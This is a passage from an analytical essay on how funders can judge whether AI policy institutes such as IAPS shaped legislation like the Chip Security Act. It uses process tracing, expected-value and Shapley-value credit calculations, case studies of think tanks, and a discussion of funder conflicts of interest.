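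| Feature | IAPS paper, 2024 | Senate bill, 8 May 2025 | House draft, 15 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Delay measured from landmark servers | Any "feasible and appropriate" technique | Pings through a landmark server, audits, certifications or another reliable method |
| Registry | Recommended, with credit to earlier authors | Commerce may record each chip's location and user | The same |
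| Timing | Feasible "in the near future" | Required within 180 days | Required within one year |
| Hardware | Software should be enough | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures | No requirement for location hardware |
| Disabling chips | A possible later use | Commerce studies ways to alter smuggled chips | No requirement for a kill switch |
| Effect on trade | Less need for broad export bans | More flexible controls and larger shipments | The same |

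The May bill and the paper share a subject but little distinctive content. "Location verification" was already the usual term, and CNAS had discussed it before IAPS's paper. Their arguments about trade match slightly better. Brass and Aarne wrote that tracking chips could reduce the need to ban exports to whole countries, and Cotton's bill directs Commerce to recommend where it could relax controls. But anyone seeking Republican votes for a new requirement on American exporters would have looked for such an argument.

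Critics called the 180-day deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. The deadline makes sense only if the drafters believed that a software update would be enough, which was Brass and Aarne's main finding. Transformer also cites an IAPS estimate that the work could take as little as six months. If IAPS gave Cotton's staff that figure before May 2025, the bill would closely match its estimate on an important detail. If IAPS made the estimate afterwards, it may only have been answering critics of a deadline that someone else had chosen.

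The strongest textual evidence is in the July House draft, which lists "Ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server", using software or firmware, as one way to comply. Congressional staff are unlikely to have come up with the idea of a landmark server by themselves, so whoever wrote the clause had probably read the technical work or talked to someone who had.

That person need not have been from IAPS. Engineers who locate computers on the internet have used the word "landmark" for years. Brass and Aarne also called their method "delay-based", while the draft has "ping-based". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, uses "ping-based" in its publication *The Chip Security Act*. The group quotes the revised bill there, so it may have taken the term from Congress. It is still a plausible rival to IAPS, because it used the term while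 working on the bill and explaining the same technology.

An unsigned, undated design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explicitly builds on Brass and Aarne's paper. It turns their survey into a seven-step procedure, from renting the servers to checking suspicious results. If someone sent this note to House staff before 15 July 2025, IAPS's research probably reached the draft through it, even if nobody at IAPS spoke to the drafters.

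The note's most distinctive recommendations cannot help settle the question yet, because no version of the bill is that detailed. For example, the note recommends taking about 20 measurements from each landmark and flagging a chip only after several suspicious readings over hours or days. Congress leaves such details to the Commerce Department, so if the bill becomes law, the department's draft regulation will be a better text to compare with the institutes' papers than the law itself.

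### What the sponsors say

None of the sponsors' main announcements mentions IAPS. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, credits no outside organisation. On the day of the 42–0 vote, Huizenga said that the bill supported the AI Action Plan and had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical help, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

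This silence is only weak evidence against IAPS's influence. Politicians seldom thank the researcher who helped with a definition, and in March 2026 Huizenga had more to gain from showing that the White House and the chip companies had been consulted. If a sponsor would publicly name the institute in one in ten cases where it had helped, and almost never otherwise, the absence of any mention would lower an evaluator's belief only from the invented 30% to about 28%.

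### Other possible sources

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is the most plausible source of the idea other than an institute. He is a former particle physicist who also designed computer chips. Shortly before the bill was introduced, he told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. With his background, he could have thought of location checks himself or understood them from any of the papers.

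Foster originally wanted a stronger bill, and told Reuters that it would also stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. This requirement is closer to the operating licences in the CNAS report than to anything Brass and Aarne recommended for immediate use. Neither chamber's bill included it, which suggests that Foster did not control the wording. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in its text of 13 May, has the same main clause as Cotton's bill from five days earlier, so one office probably wrote the core of both. In November 2026 Foster said he would propose the licensing requirement again the following year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

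In April 2025, the House committee on China published a report concluding that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. The committee later described the Chip Security Act as a response to the concerns in that report, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Foster also discussed smuggling in light of DeepSeek's success on S&P Global's podcast *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), recorded before the House bill's launch. DeepSeek helps explain why members wanted to act in the spring of 2025, but not why they chose location checks over more inspectors or heavier fines.

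IAPS may also have helped create that concern. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers took 100,000 controlled chips into China in one year, with a possible range of tens of thousands to a million. It also cites Erich Grunewald of IAPS, who estimated that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's AI training capacity. Both estimates are very uncertain, but sponsors need a figure to show that a problem is large. IAPS's claim about the bill covers only location verification, so it may understate IAPS's influence.

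Of the rival sources of influence, CNAS is the hardest to separate from IAPS. Its first report came out earlier, its second came out five months before the bill, and Aarne worked on papers for both institutes. An aide who got the idea from Aarne could have credited either institute or neither, and comparing the texts cannot show which one was the source.

Smuggling prosecutions came too late to explain the original bill, but they are a good explanation for the timing of the committee's vote. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. On 20 March Cotton and Huizenga cited the indictment of employees at Super Micro Computer, a server maker, and urged the Commerce Secretary to start carrying out parts of their bill, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026). The committee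 voted six days later.

Companies that sell location checks also wanted the bill. GeoComply, a verification firm, urged Congress to pass it in *The Chip Security Act* (2026). That paper came out in February 2026, nine months after the bill was introduced, so it fails the hoop test as a source of the bill's text. The firm could have talked to the sponsors earlier, but an evaluator would need evidence of that before treating the firm's influence as a serious rival explanation.

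### How industry changed the text

The July 2025 draft shows that the sponsors were making concessions. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" requirements and asked for a full review of technical feasibility first. Infobae reported that in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill again and called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable.

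Several changes addressed objections of this kind. The July draft extended the time before the requirement took effect from 180 days to a year. It made clear that the bill did not require a kill switch or new location hardware. It also let companies comply through on-site audits, or through certifications by American firms that control the chips. These alternatives helped with a weakness in the ping method, which cannot reach chips in data centres that have no outside connection.

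By June 2026 the requirement was weaker still. Under the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered for the defence bill, the Commerce Department would first study the possible methods and report to Congress within 210 days, then propose rules within 270 days and issue final ones within a year. The main clause required a mechanism that could show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, but only to the extent that this fitted the study's recommendations, and it no longer mentioned location verification. The department could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. The amendment kept the clause on pings and landmark servers as one option among several.

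By the standards of process tracing, the evidence that industry changed this bill is stronger than the evidence that IAPS did. The trade groups objected publicly, later texts moved towards what they had asked for, and the lead House sponsor acknowledged their feedback. The letter and the draft both date from July 2025, so their exact order is uncertain. But the request for a feasibility study clearly came before the June 2026 text, which began with one. The administration's technical help may also have moved the bill in the same direction, so not every change can be attributed to industry.

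Some of the companies' objections may have been tactical. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could do what the bill required, according to Infobae. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive testified to Congress, the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its own tool for checking chip locations. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. This supports Brass and Aarne's judgement that tracking was practical, but it does not show that the bill's drafters relied on that judgement.

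The weakening also affects what IAPS could claim if the bill becomes law. Eastland says the bill requires either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". If most exporters choose audits and paperwork, Brass and Aarne's method will be in the statute but little used. According to Infobae, CSET concluded in September 2026 that the signal-based method was the cheapest option. If Commerce ends up favouring that method, CSET's more recent study will be another possible cause.

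### The whistleblower bill

IAPS's claim about the whistleblower bill, Stop Stealing our Chips, needs different evidence. Location verification came from a small technical literature, so an unusual word such as "landmark" narrows down the possible sources. But whistleblower programmes have a famous model in a 2010 law, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, if these exceed $1 million.

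If IAPS's proposal and the bill both offered rewards of 10% to 30%, the match would be only weak evidence of influence. IAPS and the bill's drafters could each have copied the commission's rules, and a congressional lawyer would probably have started from them without any advice. In the terms of the earlier example, the shared percentages might be 80% likely if IAPS influenced the bill and 70% likely if it did not. An evaluator who began with a 30% estimate of influence would raise it only to 33%.

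A shared rule would be strong evidence of influence only if it differed from the commission's rules. Smuggled chips pass through shell companies in Malaysia and other third countries, so a programme for export controls might have special rules for foreign informants, or pay them before the government has collected any money, because the company may have vanished. IAPS's review names no such rule, so for now the claim deserves less confidence than the one about location checks.

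### The verdict on the Chip Security Act

The public record supports a fairly modest version of IAPS's claim. Its researchers described a workable method a year before the bill, and by July 2025 the House draft listed that method in terms close to theirs. Their paper, or work based on it, was somewhat more likely than not one of the sources of that clause. The evidence that IAPS influenced the original May 2025 text is much weaker, apart from the short deadline. "Incorporating IAPS research" may therefore be a fair description, but IAPS has not shown that it is.

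Little in the record supports the stronger claim that Congress would not have considered location checks without IAPS. Foster knew enough to propose them, CNAS had published the idea, and DeepSeek had given members a reason to look for new measures. Without IAPS's paper, a bill on chip location would probably still have appeared in 2025, perhaps with a longer deadline or without an explicit option for pings. The paper's effect on the committee's unanimous vote and on the defence bill is harder to see, because the prosecutions and the Nvidia scandal better explain both.

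Two records could change this verdict considerably. The first is the correspondence behind the May 2025 bills, especially whatever persuaded the drafters that six months would be enough. The second is the first House draft to include the landmark server, with the name of the person who suggested it. If an aide added the clause the day after an IAPS briefing, the claim would be close to proved. If the clause came from CNAS, the Commerce Department or the CAIS Action Fund, IAPS could claim at most indirect influence.

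Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders cannot force the sponsors' offices to release these papers. They could request the Commerce Department's records of its technical advice, though the department may withhold much of them. IAPS could more easily show a funder, in confidence, its emails to congressional staff from before 15 July 2025, with the aides' names removed and the dates left in.

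## Estimating how much difference an institute made, and what it was worth

Even if IAPS's emails proved that it supplied the clause on pings in the Chip Security Act, its funders would still have to judge whether the clause was worth the money. They would need to estimate how much the clause improves the policy and compare that with the cost of the work.

An institute can change the probability of a decision, its date or its content. To combine probability and content, an evaluator multiplies the chance that a policy passes by its value if it does, once with the institute's work and once without. The difference between the two results, divided by the cost of the work, is the return on each dollar:

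(p₁ × V₁ − p₀ × V₀) ÷ C

Here p₁ and V₁ are the policy's probability and value with the institute's work, p₀ and V₀ are its probability and value without that work, and C is the cost.

In an invented example, a bill requiring companies to report AI accidents has a 30% chance of passing and would be worth $500 million to the public if it passed, so its expected value is $150 million. An institute persuades the sponsor to widen the definition of an accident. This raises the value of the bill if passed to $600 million, but it loses votes and lowers the chance of passing to 28%. The expected value is now $168 million, a gain of $18 million. If the institute spent $2 million on the work, it produced $9 of expected public value per dollar. Had the chance fallen to 24%, the change would have reduced the bill's expected value by $6 million, yet the institute might still have reported the wider definition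 as a success in its annual review.

If the decision was coming anyway, it is simpler to estimate how much sooner the institute made it happen. If an institute gets a rule worth $50 million a year adopted six months earlier, it has added about $25 million.

| Term | What an evaluator can use | How good the estimate can be |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Accounts and records of staff time | Good for a whole institute, rough for one paper |
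| Change in content | Dated drafts and rival proposals | Good if the drafts are available |
| Change in date | Legislative calendars, the pace of similar laws elsewhere | Fair if the decision was coming anyway |
| Change in probability | Vote counts, forecasts, officials' accounts | A range, often a wide one |
| Value of the policy | Studies of similar policies already in force | Fair for a tax credit, mostly a guess for AI |

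Estimates of value involve the most guesswork for rules meant to prevent a rare disaster. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a rule that lowers its probability by one in a million is worth $10 million, and one that lowers it by one in ten thousand is worth $1 billion. There is no record of past AI disasters that a funder could use to judge which figure is closer.

A funder can avoid part of this problem by working out how valuable a policy would have to be to justify the cost of the work. Suppose that Brass and Aarne's paper on location verification cost $200,000 and that the bill becomes law. An evaluator might put the chance that the paper was a source of the ping clause at 50%, the chance that nobody else would have supplied the clause without the paper at 40%, and the chance that exporters will use pings widely at 30%. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 6% chance that the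 paper led to wide use of pings that would not otherwise have happened. The paper was then worth its cost if wide use of pings is worth at least $3.3 million more than the audits and paperwork that exporters would use instead.

That target seems easy only because the calculation leaves out the institute's other work. If 19 other papers cost the same and achieved nothing, the benefit from this one has to cover the full $4 million, and pings would have to be worth $67 million more than the alternatives. If funders count only the cost of successful projects, nearly every institute will look like good value.

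### Dividing credit between two groups

Several institutes usually work on the same bill, so separate estimates of each one's effect can add up to more than their combined effect.

| Who works on the bill | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| Neither group | 10% |
| A alone | 30% |
| B alone | 20% |
| Both groups | 50% |

A can truthfully tell its funder that without its work the chance would have been 20% instead of 50%, a difference of 30 percentage points. B can truthfully claim 20 points, because without it the chance would have been 30%. The claims add up to 50 points, but the two groups together raised the chance by only 40. They help each other, perhaps because A persuades Republicans and B persuades Democrats, and both count the extra 10 points gained by working together.

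In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the groups that produced it. An evaluator imagines the groups joining one at a time, notes how much each adds when it joins, and averages each group's contribution over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Points A adds | Points B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 20 |
| B, then A | 30 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 15 |

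The averages add up to 40, so nobody counts the same points twice. The method also gives credit to groups that duplicate each other's work. If either group alone could have raised the chance to 50% and the second added nothing, each one's "without us" figure would be zero, but its Shapley value would be 20 points.

The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit for past work, but it can mislead a funder who is deciding what to fund next. Suppose the bill is worth $100 million, A will work on it in any case, and B needs $17 million. B's Shapley share is worth only $15 million, which makes B look too expensive. But without B the chance of passing would fall by 20 points, a loss of $20 million in expected value. The "without us" figure is the right one for that decision, as long as A's plans are fixed.

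The result also depends on whom the evaluator includes. If the bill could not pass without its sponsor, the sponsor belongs in the calculation. Averaging over all six orders in which the three could join then gives the sponsor about 28 of the 50 points, A about 13 and B about 8. A's credit almost halves, although its work is the same. Each added participant doubles the number of combinations that need a probability, so ten participants need 1,024 probabilities. Nobody can observe these probabilities, and for most bills a funder can realistically only rank the groups and rule out claims that add up to more than 100%.

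### What the simple sum leaves out

The value of a policy depends partly on how long it lasts, and a later government can reverse it. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, so an evaluator who had assumed it would last ten years would have overstated the value of its reporting duties about eightfold. Laws are usually harder to undo than executive orders, so an institute that wins a modest law may achieve more than one that wins an ambitious order. Founders Pledge chose some of its five AI grants in the first half of 2026 partly because governments can dismantle the institutions that are supposed to evaluate AI.

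The policy may also turn out to be harmful, and people who share a goal can disagree about which policies are. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the federal centre that tests AI models, but also overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, in *The Flood*, argues that the safety gains would have been real and that the campaign may discourage other politicians from proposing compromises. He admits that he liked the draft and thinks it would probably have failed anyway. Funders could disagree about whether to record the bill's defeat as a large benefit or a loss.

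An evaluator who is unsure whether a policy is beneficial or harmful can include both possibilities in the estimate. A policy with a 60% chance of being worth $100 million and a 40% chance of costing $80 million has an expected value of $28 million. A funder who counted only the $100 million would overstate that value more than threefold.

New work can also displace other work. When an institute hires a good analyst from a ministry, the ministry loses that analyst's work. A grant may also displace other funding, because other donors give less or the institute stops looking for more.

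### How Open Philanthropy valued a think tank

The most detailed published estimate of this kind is about global development. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Global Development* (2016) explains a grant of $3 million over three years to the center (CGD), a Washington think tank that studies how rich countries' policies affect poor people. Open Philanthropy believed that a few large successes account for most of a think tank's effect on policy, so it examined four of CGD's largest and clearest claims of policy influence and added a more recent case.

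| Claimed success | CGD's influence, as Open Philanthropy judged it | Benefit, as Open Philanthropy judged it |
|---|---|---|
| The US let Japan re-export rice during the 2008 price spike | Clear for the US decision, uncertain for prices | Perhaps around $1 billion for consumers, at producers' expense |
| Debt relief for Nigeria | No deal likely at that time without CGD | Around $1 billion |
| A $1.5 billion promise by donors to buy a new vaccine | CGD designed the scheme, which would not have happened otherwise | Unclear, since companies might soon have made the vaccine anyway |
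| More infrastructure lending by the African Development Bank | Plausible but unverified | Unknown |
| Power Africa, a US electricity programme | A meaningful part in shaping it | Unclear, since some of the money would have gone to other development projects |

The value of CGD's contribution to Nigeria's debt deal depends heavily on when the deal would have happened without CGD. The deal cut Nigeria's debt by $30 billion, but Nigeria paid $12 billion for it, and Open Philanthropy assumed that CGD had only prevented a five-year delay. On that basis, the benefit of CGD's work was about a thirtieth of the $30 billion. The benefit would be far larger if Nigeria would otherwise have waited 20 years, and nobody can check which assumption is right.

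Open Philanthropy's analyst guessed that Japan's announcement shortened the spike in rice prices by about two weeks. The world produces about 500 million tonnes of rice a year, or about 20 million tonnes every two weeks. At a price difference of $150 a tonne, consumers would have saved $3 billion. The analyst thought this was too high because countries trade little of their rice on world markets, and the published estimate is about $1 billion.

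Open Philanthropy concluded that one or two of CGD's projects had probably produced a few billion dollars of value for people in poor countries. CGD had spent about $150 million in 15 years, so Open Philanthropy estimated, as a rough lower bound, that CGD's work had been worth at least ten times that sum to poor people.

If the rice and debt cases were worth exactly $1 billion each, their combined value would be about 13 times CGD's spending. Without the rice case, which was largely a transfer from farmers to consumers, the figure falls to about seven. Comparing a few successes with an organisation's total spending gives a fair lower bound only if none of its other projects did serious harm. Open Philanthropy would not have noticed such harm, because it chose its cases from among the successes.

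A past return of ten to one is also an average, and the next dollar may achieve less. Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that CGD was already large and well established. CGD also expected to give up about $300,000 a year in restricted funding if it received $1 million a year in unrestricted funding, so the grant would raise its annual budget by only about $700,000. Open Philanthropy thought the grant would most likely have little or no humanitarian effect, but justified it by the chance of a very large one. It renewed the grant in 2019 at the same amount, saying it had relied largely on its earlier decision because three years was too short to judge by.

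With a founding grant, by contrast, the funder can compare the institute's whole record with a world in which the institute did not exist. Such grants may be common. Coefficient Giving's *Funder-Initiated Startups* reports that funders seem to have played a major part in creating five of ten well-known American think tanks, though its author had only skimmed the think tanks' Wikipedia pages. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant for CSET was a founding grant, so Open Philanthropy could fairly credit it with most of what CSET achieved, unless someone else would have started a similar centre.

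Open Philanthropy also hired historians to study older think tanks. One study tested the claim by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP) that it had created the concept of state earned income tax credits, which supplement the wages of low-paid workers. CBPP said that no state had a credit before it began and 26 did afterwards. Muehlhauser (2018), in *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, reports that CBPP was not involved in the earliest programmes. Of the 30 states that had a credit by then, half had no organisation affiliated with CBPP's efforts before they adopted it, although CBPP worked with other groups in some of those states. The study still found that CBPP was probably an important cause of some states' programmes.

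The states that did not adopt a credit matter just as much. Suppose affiliates were also working in 10 of those 20 states. Then 15 of the 25 states with an affiliate would have adopted a credit, and so would 15 of the 25 without. Both groups would have a 60% adoption rate, so there would be no sign that affiliates made a difference. CBPP's best figure needs the same caution. Six of the seven states that made their credit more generous, by paying it even to people who owed no tax, had a CBPP partner at the time. That would not be impressive if nearly all states had one.

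In 2020, evaluators had few completed AI policy decisions to value in this way. In *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*, published that year, the author suspected that some work on AI governance had improved the odds of a good outcome.

### Contribution analysis, interviews and scored predictions

Many donors want more definite evidence of results. Jack Lewars reports in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* that 13 of 22 major donors surveyed by Future Matters, a Berlin think tank, could not tell whether work on AI governance achieves anything.

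Contribution analysis, developed by the Canadian evaluator John Mayne around 2000, is a common method when nobody can run an experiment. The evaluator writes down each step by which the work was supposed to have an effect, including what could have gone wrong, and collects evidence for each step and for other explanations. She then gathers more evidence on the steps where it is weakest. Suppose an institute claims that its paper led a ministry to add questions about AI to its labour survey. The steps might be that the survey's designers received the paper, thought its questions better than their own, found money to ask them and published the answers. If the evaluator can confirm every step except the second, she should interview the designers instead of collecting more proof that they received the paper.

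The result is a reasoned judgement about whether the work was one of the causes. Process tracing can make that judgement more precise, but neither method measures how much the work changed the probability of the outcome. The evaluator still has to estimate that. She should give a range, such as 5 to 20 percentage points, and check whether the grant would look worthwhile at both ends.

Interviews can be quick and cheap. Lewars has found it "surprisingly effective" to phone congressional staff and ask how influential a group was. An aide who is asked "Did the institute help you?" will probably say yes to be polite, so it is better to ask first why the draft changed and whose advice the office used, and to name the institute only at the end. It also helps to interview officials who opposed the measure, since they often know what nearly stopped it and have no reason to flatter the institute.

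Founders Pledge relied on interviews with fellows and others in American policy to assess the Horizon fellowship. It called Horizon one of the best bets in its field and said that more money could achieve more "without necessarily displacing other funders". But its assessment includes no cost-effectiveness estimate, and people who are glad to have a free expert are not well placed to judge who would otherwise have filled the post.

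Public figures allow a rough estimate of Horizon's cost per fellow. Grantable's profile of Horizon counts $30.1 million in grants to it in US tax filings for 2022 to 2024, and Founders Pledge counts more than 50 fellows, which works out to about $600,000 per fellow. This may be too high, since Horizon also runs workshops and a careers website and may not have spent all the money. If two-thirds of the fellows would have entered public service anyway, each additional person cost about $1.8 million. A funder would then have to decide whether an extra AI expert in a Senate office is worth that much, which depends on what the expert changes. Lewars recalls one group reporting that someone it had placed wrote a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council. About a week earlier, the administration had done the opposite of what the memo recommended.

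Outside experts can also review the evidence. They notice things a general evaluator would miss, for example that a supposedly original clause is standard in export law. Each expert should estimate the institute's effect separately before the group discusses it, because otherwise the others tend to defer to the most senior expert.

Lewars mainly recommends that funders and grantees agree on a few targets before a grant is paid, and that the grantee estimate the probability of meeting each one. His firm, which sells this kind of advice, helped a climate group do so in 2025. The group estimated a 25% chance of protecting a Department of Energy loan programme and a 65% chance that a bipartisan bill on permits would pass. The funder scores the targets once a year and keeps the failures in the record. Lewars says another grantee boasted of making 20 policy recommendations and admitted only when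 questioned that officials had fully or partly carried out about a fifth of them.

Exaggerating is riskier when a group has to state its probability of meeting each target. A group that lists ten targets at 80% each and meets three has either exaggerated or misjudged its chances. If it meets all ten year after year, it is probably choosing easy ones. Lewars thinks writing a plan should take a grantee about half a day, but a commenter who had worked inside such an organisation replied that it usually takes longer and that the work multiplies when every funder wants its own indicators.

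These forecasts still do not measure influence, because the permit bill could pass, as the group predicted, without the group's help. A funder could also ask for the chance that the bill passes if the group does nothing. If the group says 65% with its work and 60% without, it is claiming to raise the bill's chances by five percentage points. Independent forecasters could supply the second number, because they would gain nothing by making it low. One bill could not show whether the five-point estimate was right, but after 50 bills the funder would at least know whether the forecasters' numbers were reliable.

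### Judging the organisation over many years

Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The elusive craft of evaluating advocacy*, recommend that funders support a range of efforts and look at the return on all their grants over the longest possible period, rather than judge campaigns one at a time. According to BetterEvaluation, they count research as advocacy, so their argument also covers policy institutes. They think politics is too unpredictable for standard measures, because a tactic that wins one year can fail the next. They therefore advise funders to judge whether an organisation has a good strategy, adapts when conditions change, and is useful to others working on the same issue. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who has to reach a judgement from incomplete information.

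An institute's results depend partly on luck. If a skilled institute makes ten attempts to change policy, each with a 10% chance of success, it has a 35% chance of failing at all of them. A weak institute with a 2% chance on each attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. A funder who looked only at these results could therefore drop the better institute and keep the worse one. Events such as Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 add to the role of luck, since an institute with a good draft bill may have found no sponsor in August and three a month later.

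Their advice is hard to follow. Donors and colleagues may call an institute strategic because it is well connected, or because they heard others say so. A funder who believes in an institute's skill can explain away any number of failures as bad luck. Open Philanthropy had 15 years of results for CGD, but none of the main AI institutes has existed that long.

The evidence behind the article is also thin. Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, admires it but notes that it is "largely free of data and citations". The Hewlett Foundation, which itself funds policy institutes, supported the article's publication. Stanford Social Innovation Review, which published the article, later ran a piece by practitioners who objected to treating evaluation as "a form of trained judgment" and thought evaluation could be more rigorous. The journal's *Assessing Advocacy* proposes a checklist of nine conditions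 for success, including effective champions and good timing, to support expert judgement when funders choose between projects.

Teles and Schmitt are probably right that funders should judge the organisation, at least when it makes many small attempts. But a funder can assess its skill without relying mainly on its reputation. Scored predictions help, because an institute that understands Congress should be better than an outsider at predicting which bills will advance. It also helps if the institute recorded its changes of course at the time. If it dropped a proposal in March because committee staff had explained why it would fail, and returned in June with a better one, it has shown that it can adapt, even if neither proposal passed.

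### When institutes advise the funders who assess them

Funders learn about policy partly from the institutes they pay, which can make their assessments circular. The Center for Global Development (CGD) is a well-documented example. Karnofsky (2013), in *Grant to Center for Global Development (CGD)*, explains an earlier grant of $300,000 that Good Ventures made with advice from GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. GiveWell was relying on CGD's staff to learn about migration, infrastructure and other possible causes. Karnofsky wrote that a grant would improve GiveWell's access to the staff, and he chose an amount large enough to make talking to GiveWell worth CGD's time. He also admitted that "we know little about CGD's influence".

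His reasonable defence was that GiveWell could judge the quality of CGD's research because it used the research itself. A funder can tell from experience whether an institute's analysts are careful and honest, but it learns little from that experience about how officials respond to them. A funder that has taken its view of migration policy from an institute is also likely to agree that the institute's migration policies are good.

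Three years later Open Philanthropy checked CGD's influence and published its reasoning, which was an improvement because readers could see and dispute its assumptions. But it drew its cases mostly from CGD's own list, and CGD's staff reviewed the page before publication. *History of Philanthropy Case Study* (Karnofsky, 2016) then quoted the tenfold estimate when introducing a history of CGD that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Readers who see the estimate in both places could mistake it for two findings, although it came from one set of rough calculations.

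People also move between institutes and funders. In July 2026 Caleb Watney, co-founder and joint head of the Institute for Progress, took charge of Coefficient Giving's grants for American AI policy. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says that the funder was an early supporter of his institute and that the institute has "an incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact". The announcement gives no estimate or example of that impact. Coefficient Giving may have good evidence, and someone who has run an institute can spot exaggeration better than most grantmakers. But Watney may now have to assess his former institute, its competitors and the approach to policy he helped develop, and a manager tends to value the kind of work that made his career.

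Rethink Priorities has also both advised funders and received their money. It has done paid research for Open Philanthropy on where to give, and its AI institute, IAPS, depended on a grant from Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer. Neither arrangement is improper, but a funder that values the advice has a reason to keep the adviser solvent, and the adviser has a reason not to tell the funder that its grants are failing.

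An outside evaluation can remove some of this circularity if the evaluator does not depend on the result. Several funders could jointly pay a fixed fee and bar the evaluator from applying to them for grants for a few years. The evaluator should choose some cases at random from everything the institute attempted, including its failures, and ask people who disagree with the institute's aims to comment on the draft. The institute should be able to correct factual errors but not change the conclusions, and the funders should agree in advance to publish the report, perhaps without officials' names. Even 1% of IAPS's $11.5 million grant ($115,000) would pay for a researcher to examine a few decisions thoroughly.

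AI policy is a small field, and the people who know enough about chip controls to judge an institute have often worked for one or hope to, which limits their independence. A panel could therefore include specialists in another subject, such as tax or drug policy, who know how legislatures work and have no stake in AI grants. They could judge whether the institute had influence, while others assess the value of the policy.

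CBPP had an evaluation of this kind in 1990, commissioned by the Rockefeller Foundation. According to Muehlhauser, it concluded that CBPP's state work was not as good as its federal work. It recommended that CBPP either give up the state work or hire someone to rethink it. CBPP hired Iris Lav, who radically changed the strategy and then raised money for it from the Ford Foundation and others.

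## Checking for the effect of funders and conflicts of interest

Many critics of AI policy institutes accept that the institutes have influence but object to who funds it. Their complaint usually mixes three claims: that a funder tells researchers what to conclude, that it picks researchers who already agree with it, and that its money makes some views more prominent than others. Any of these can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

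| Question | Evidence that it does | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Does the funder dictate findings? | Emails asking for another conclusion; a contract with a veto; a finished study that never appeared | Published results that the funder disliked; a contract that gives the institute the final word |
| Does it choose people who agree? | Selection criteria that mention beliefs; equally good applicants who disagreed and got nothing | Grantees who reject the funder's basic premises and keep their grants |
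| Does its money make some views more prominent? | Officials hear a view far more often than its support among experts would suggest, and the gap opened after the grants | The same balance of views among advisers whom the funder does not pay |

Funding can change the advice Congress hears even if no researcher changes what they say. Suppose ten researchers want to advise Congress, and five worry mostly about future catastrophes and five about discrimination by today's AI systems. A donor pays for four from the first group to work in Washington, while only one from the second finds funding. Aides will hear about catastrophes four times as often as discrimination, although the ten researchers are evenly split.

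### Politico's charge against Open Philanthropy

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that, through the Horizon fellowship, Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI.

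Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would deal with the subject once and then lose interest.

Politico found no case of Open Philanthropy dictating a conclusion. RAND said strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Both had an interest in saying so, but their critics offered no email or altered draft to contradict them.

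The evidence on selection is better. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy described suitable applicants as people who shared its interest in global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. In the same document, it welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. People can also be interested in catastrophic risk without believing that it is high. Still, those who think the subject is a distraction would probably not have applied.

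Politico's strongest evidence is about prominence. Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded $2,869,940 for one year's class of fellows, and in spring 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. Groups worried about present harms had much less money. Several, including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union, held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that September, but Raji thought they were badly outmatched.

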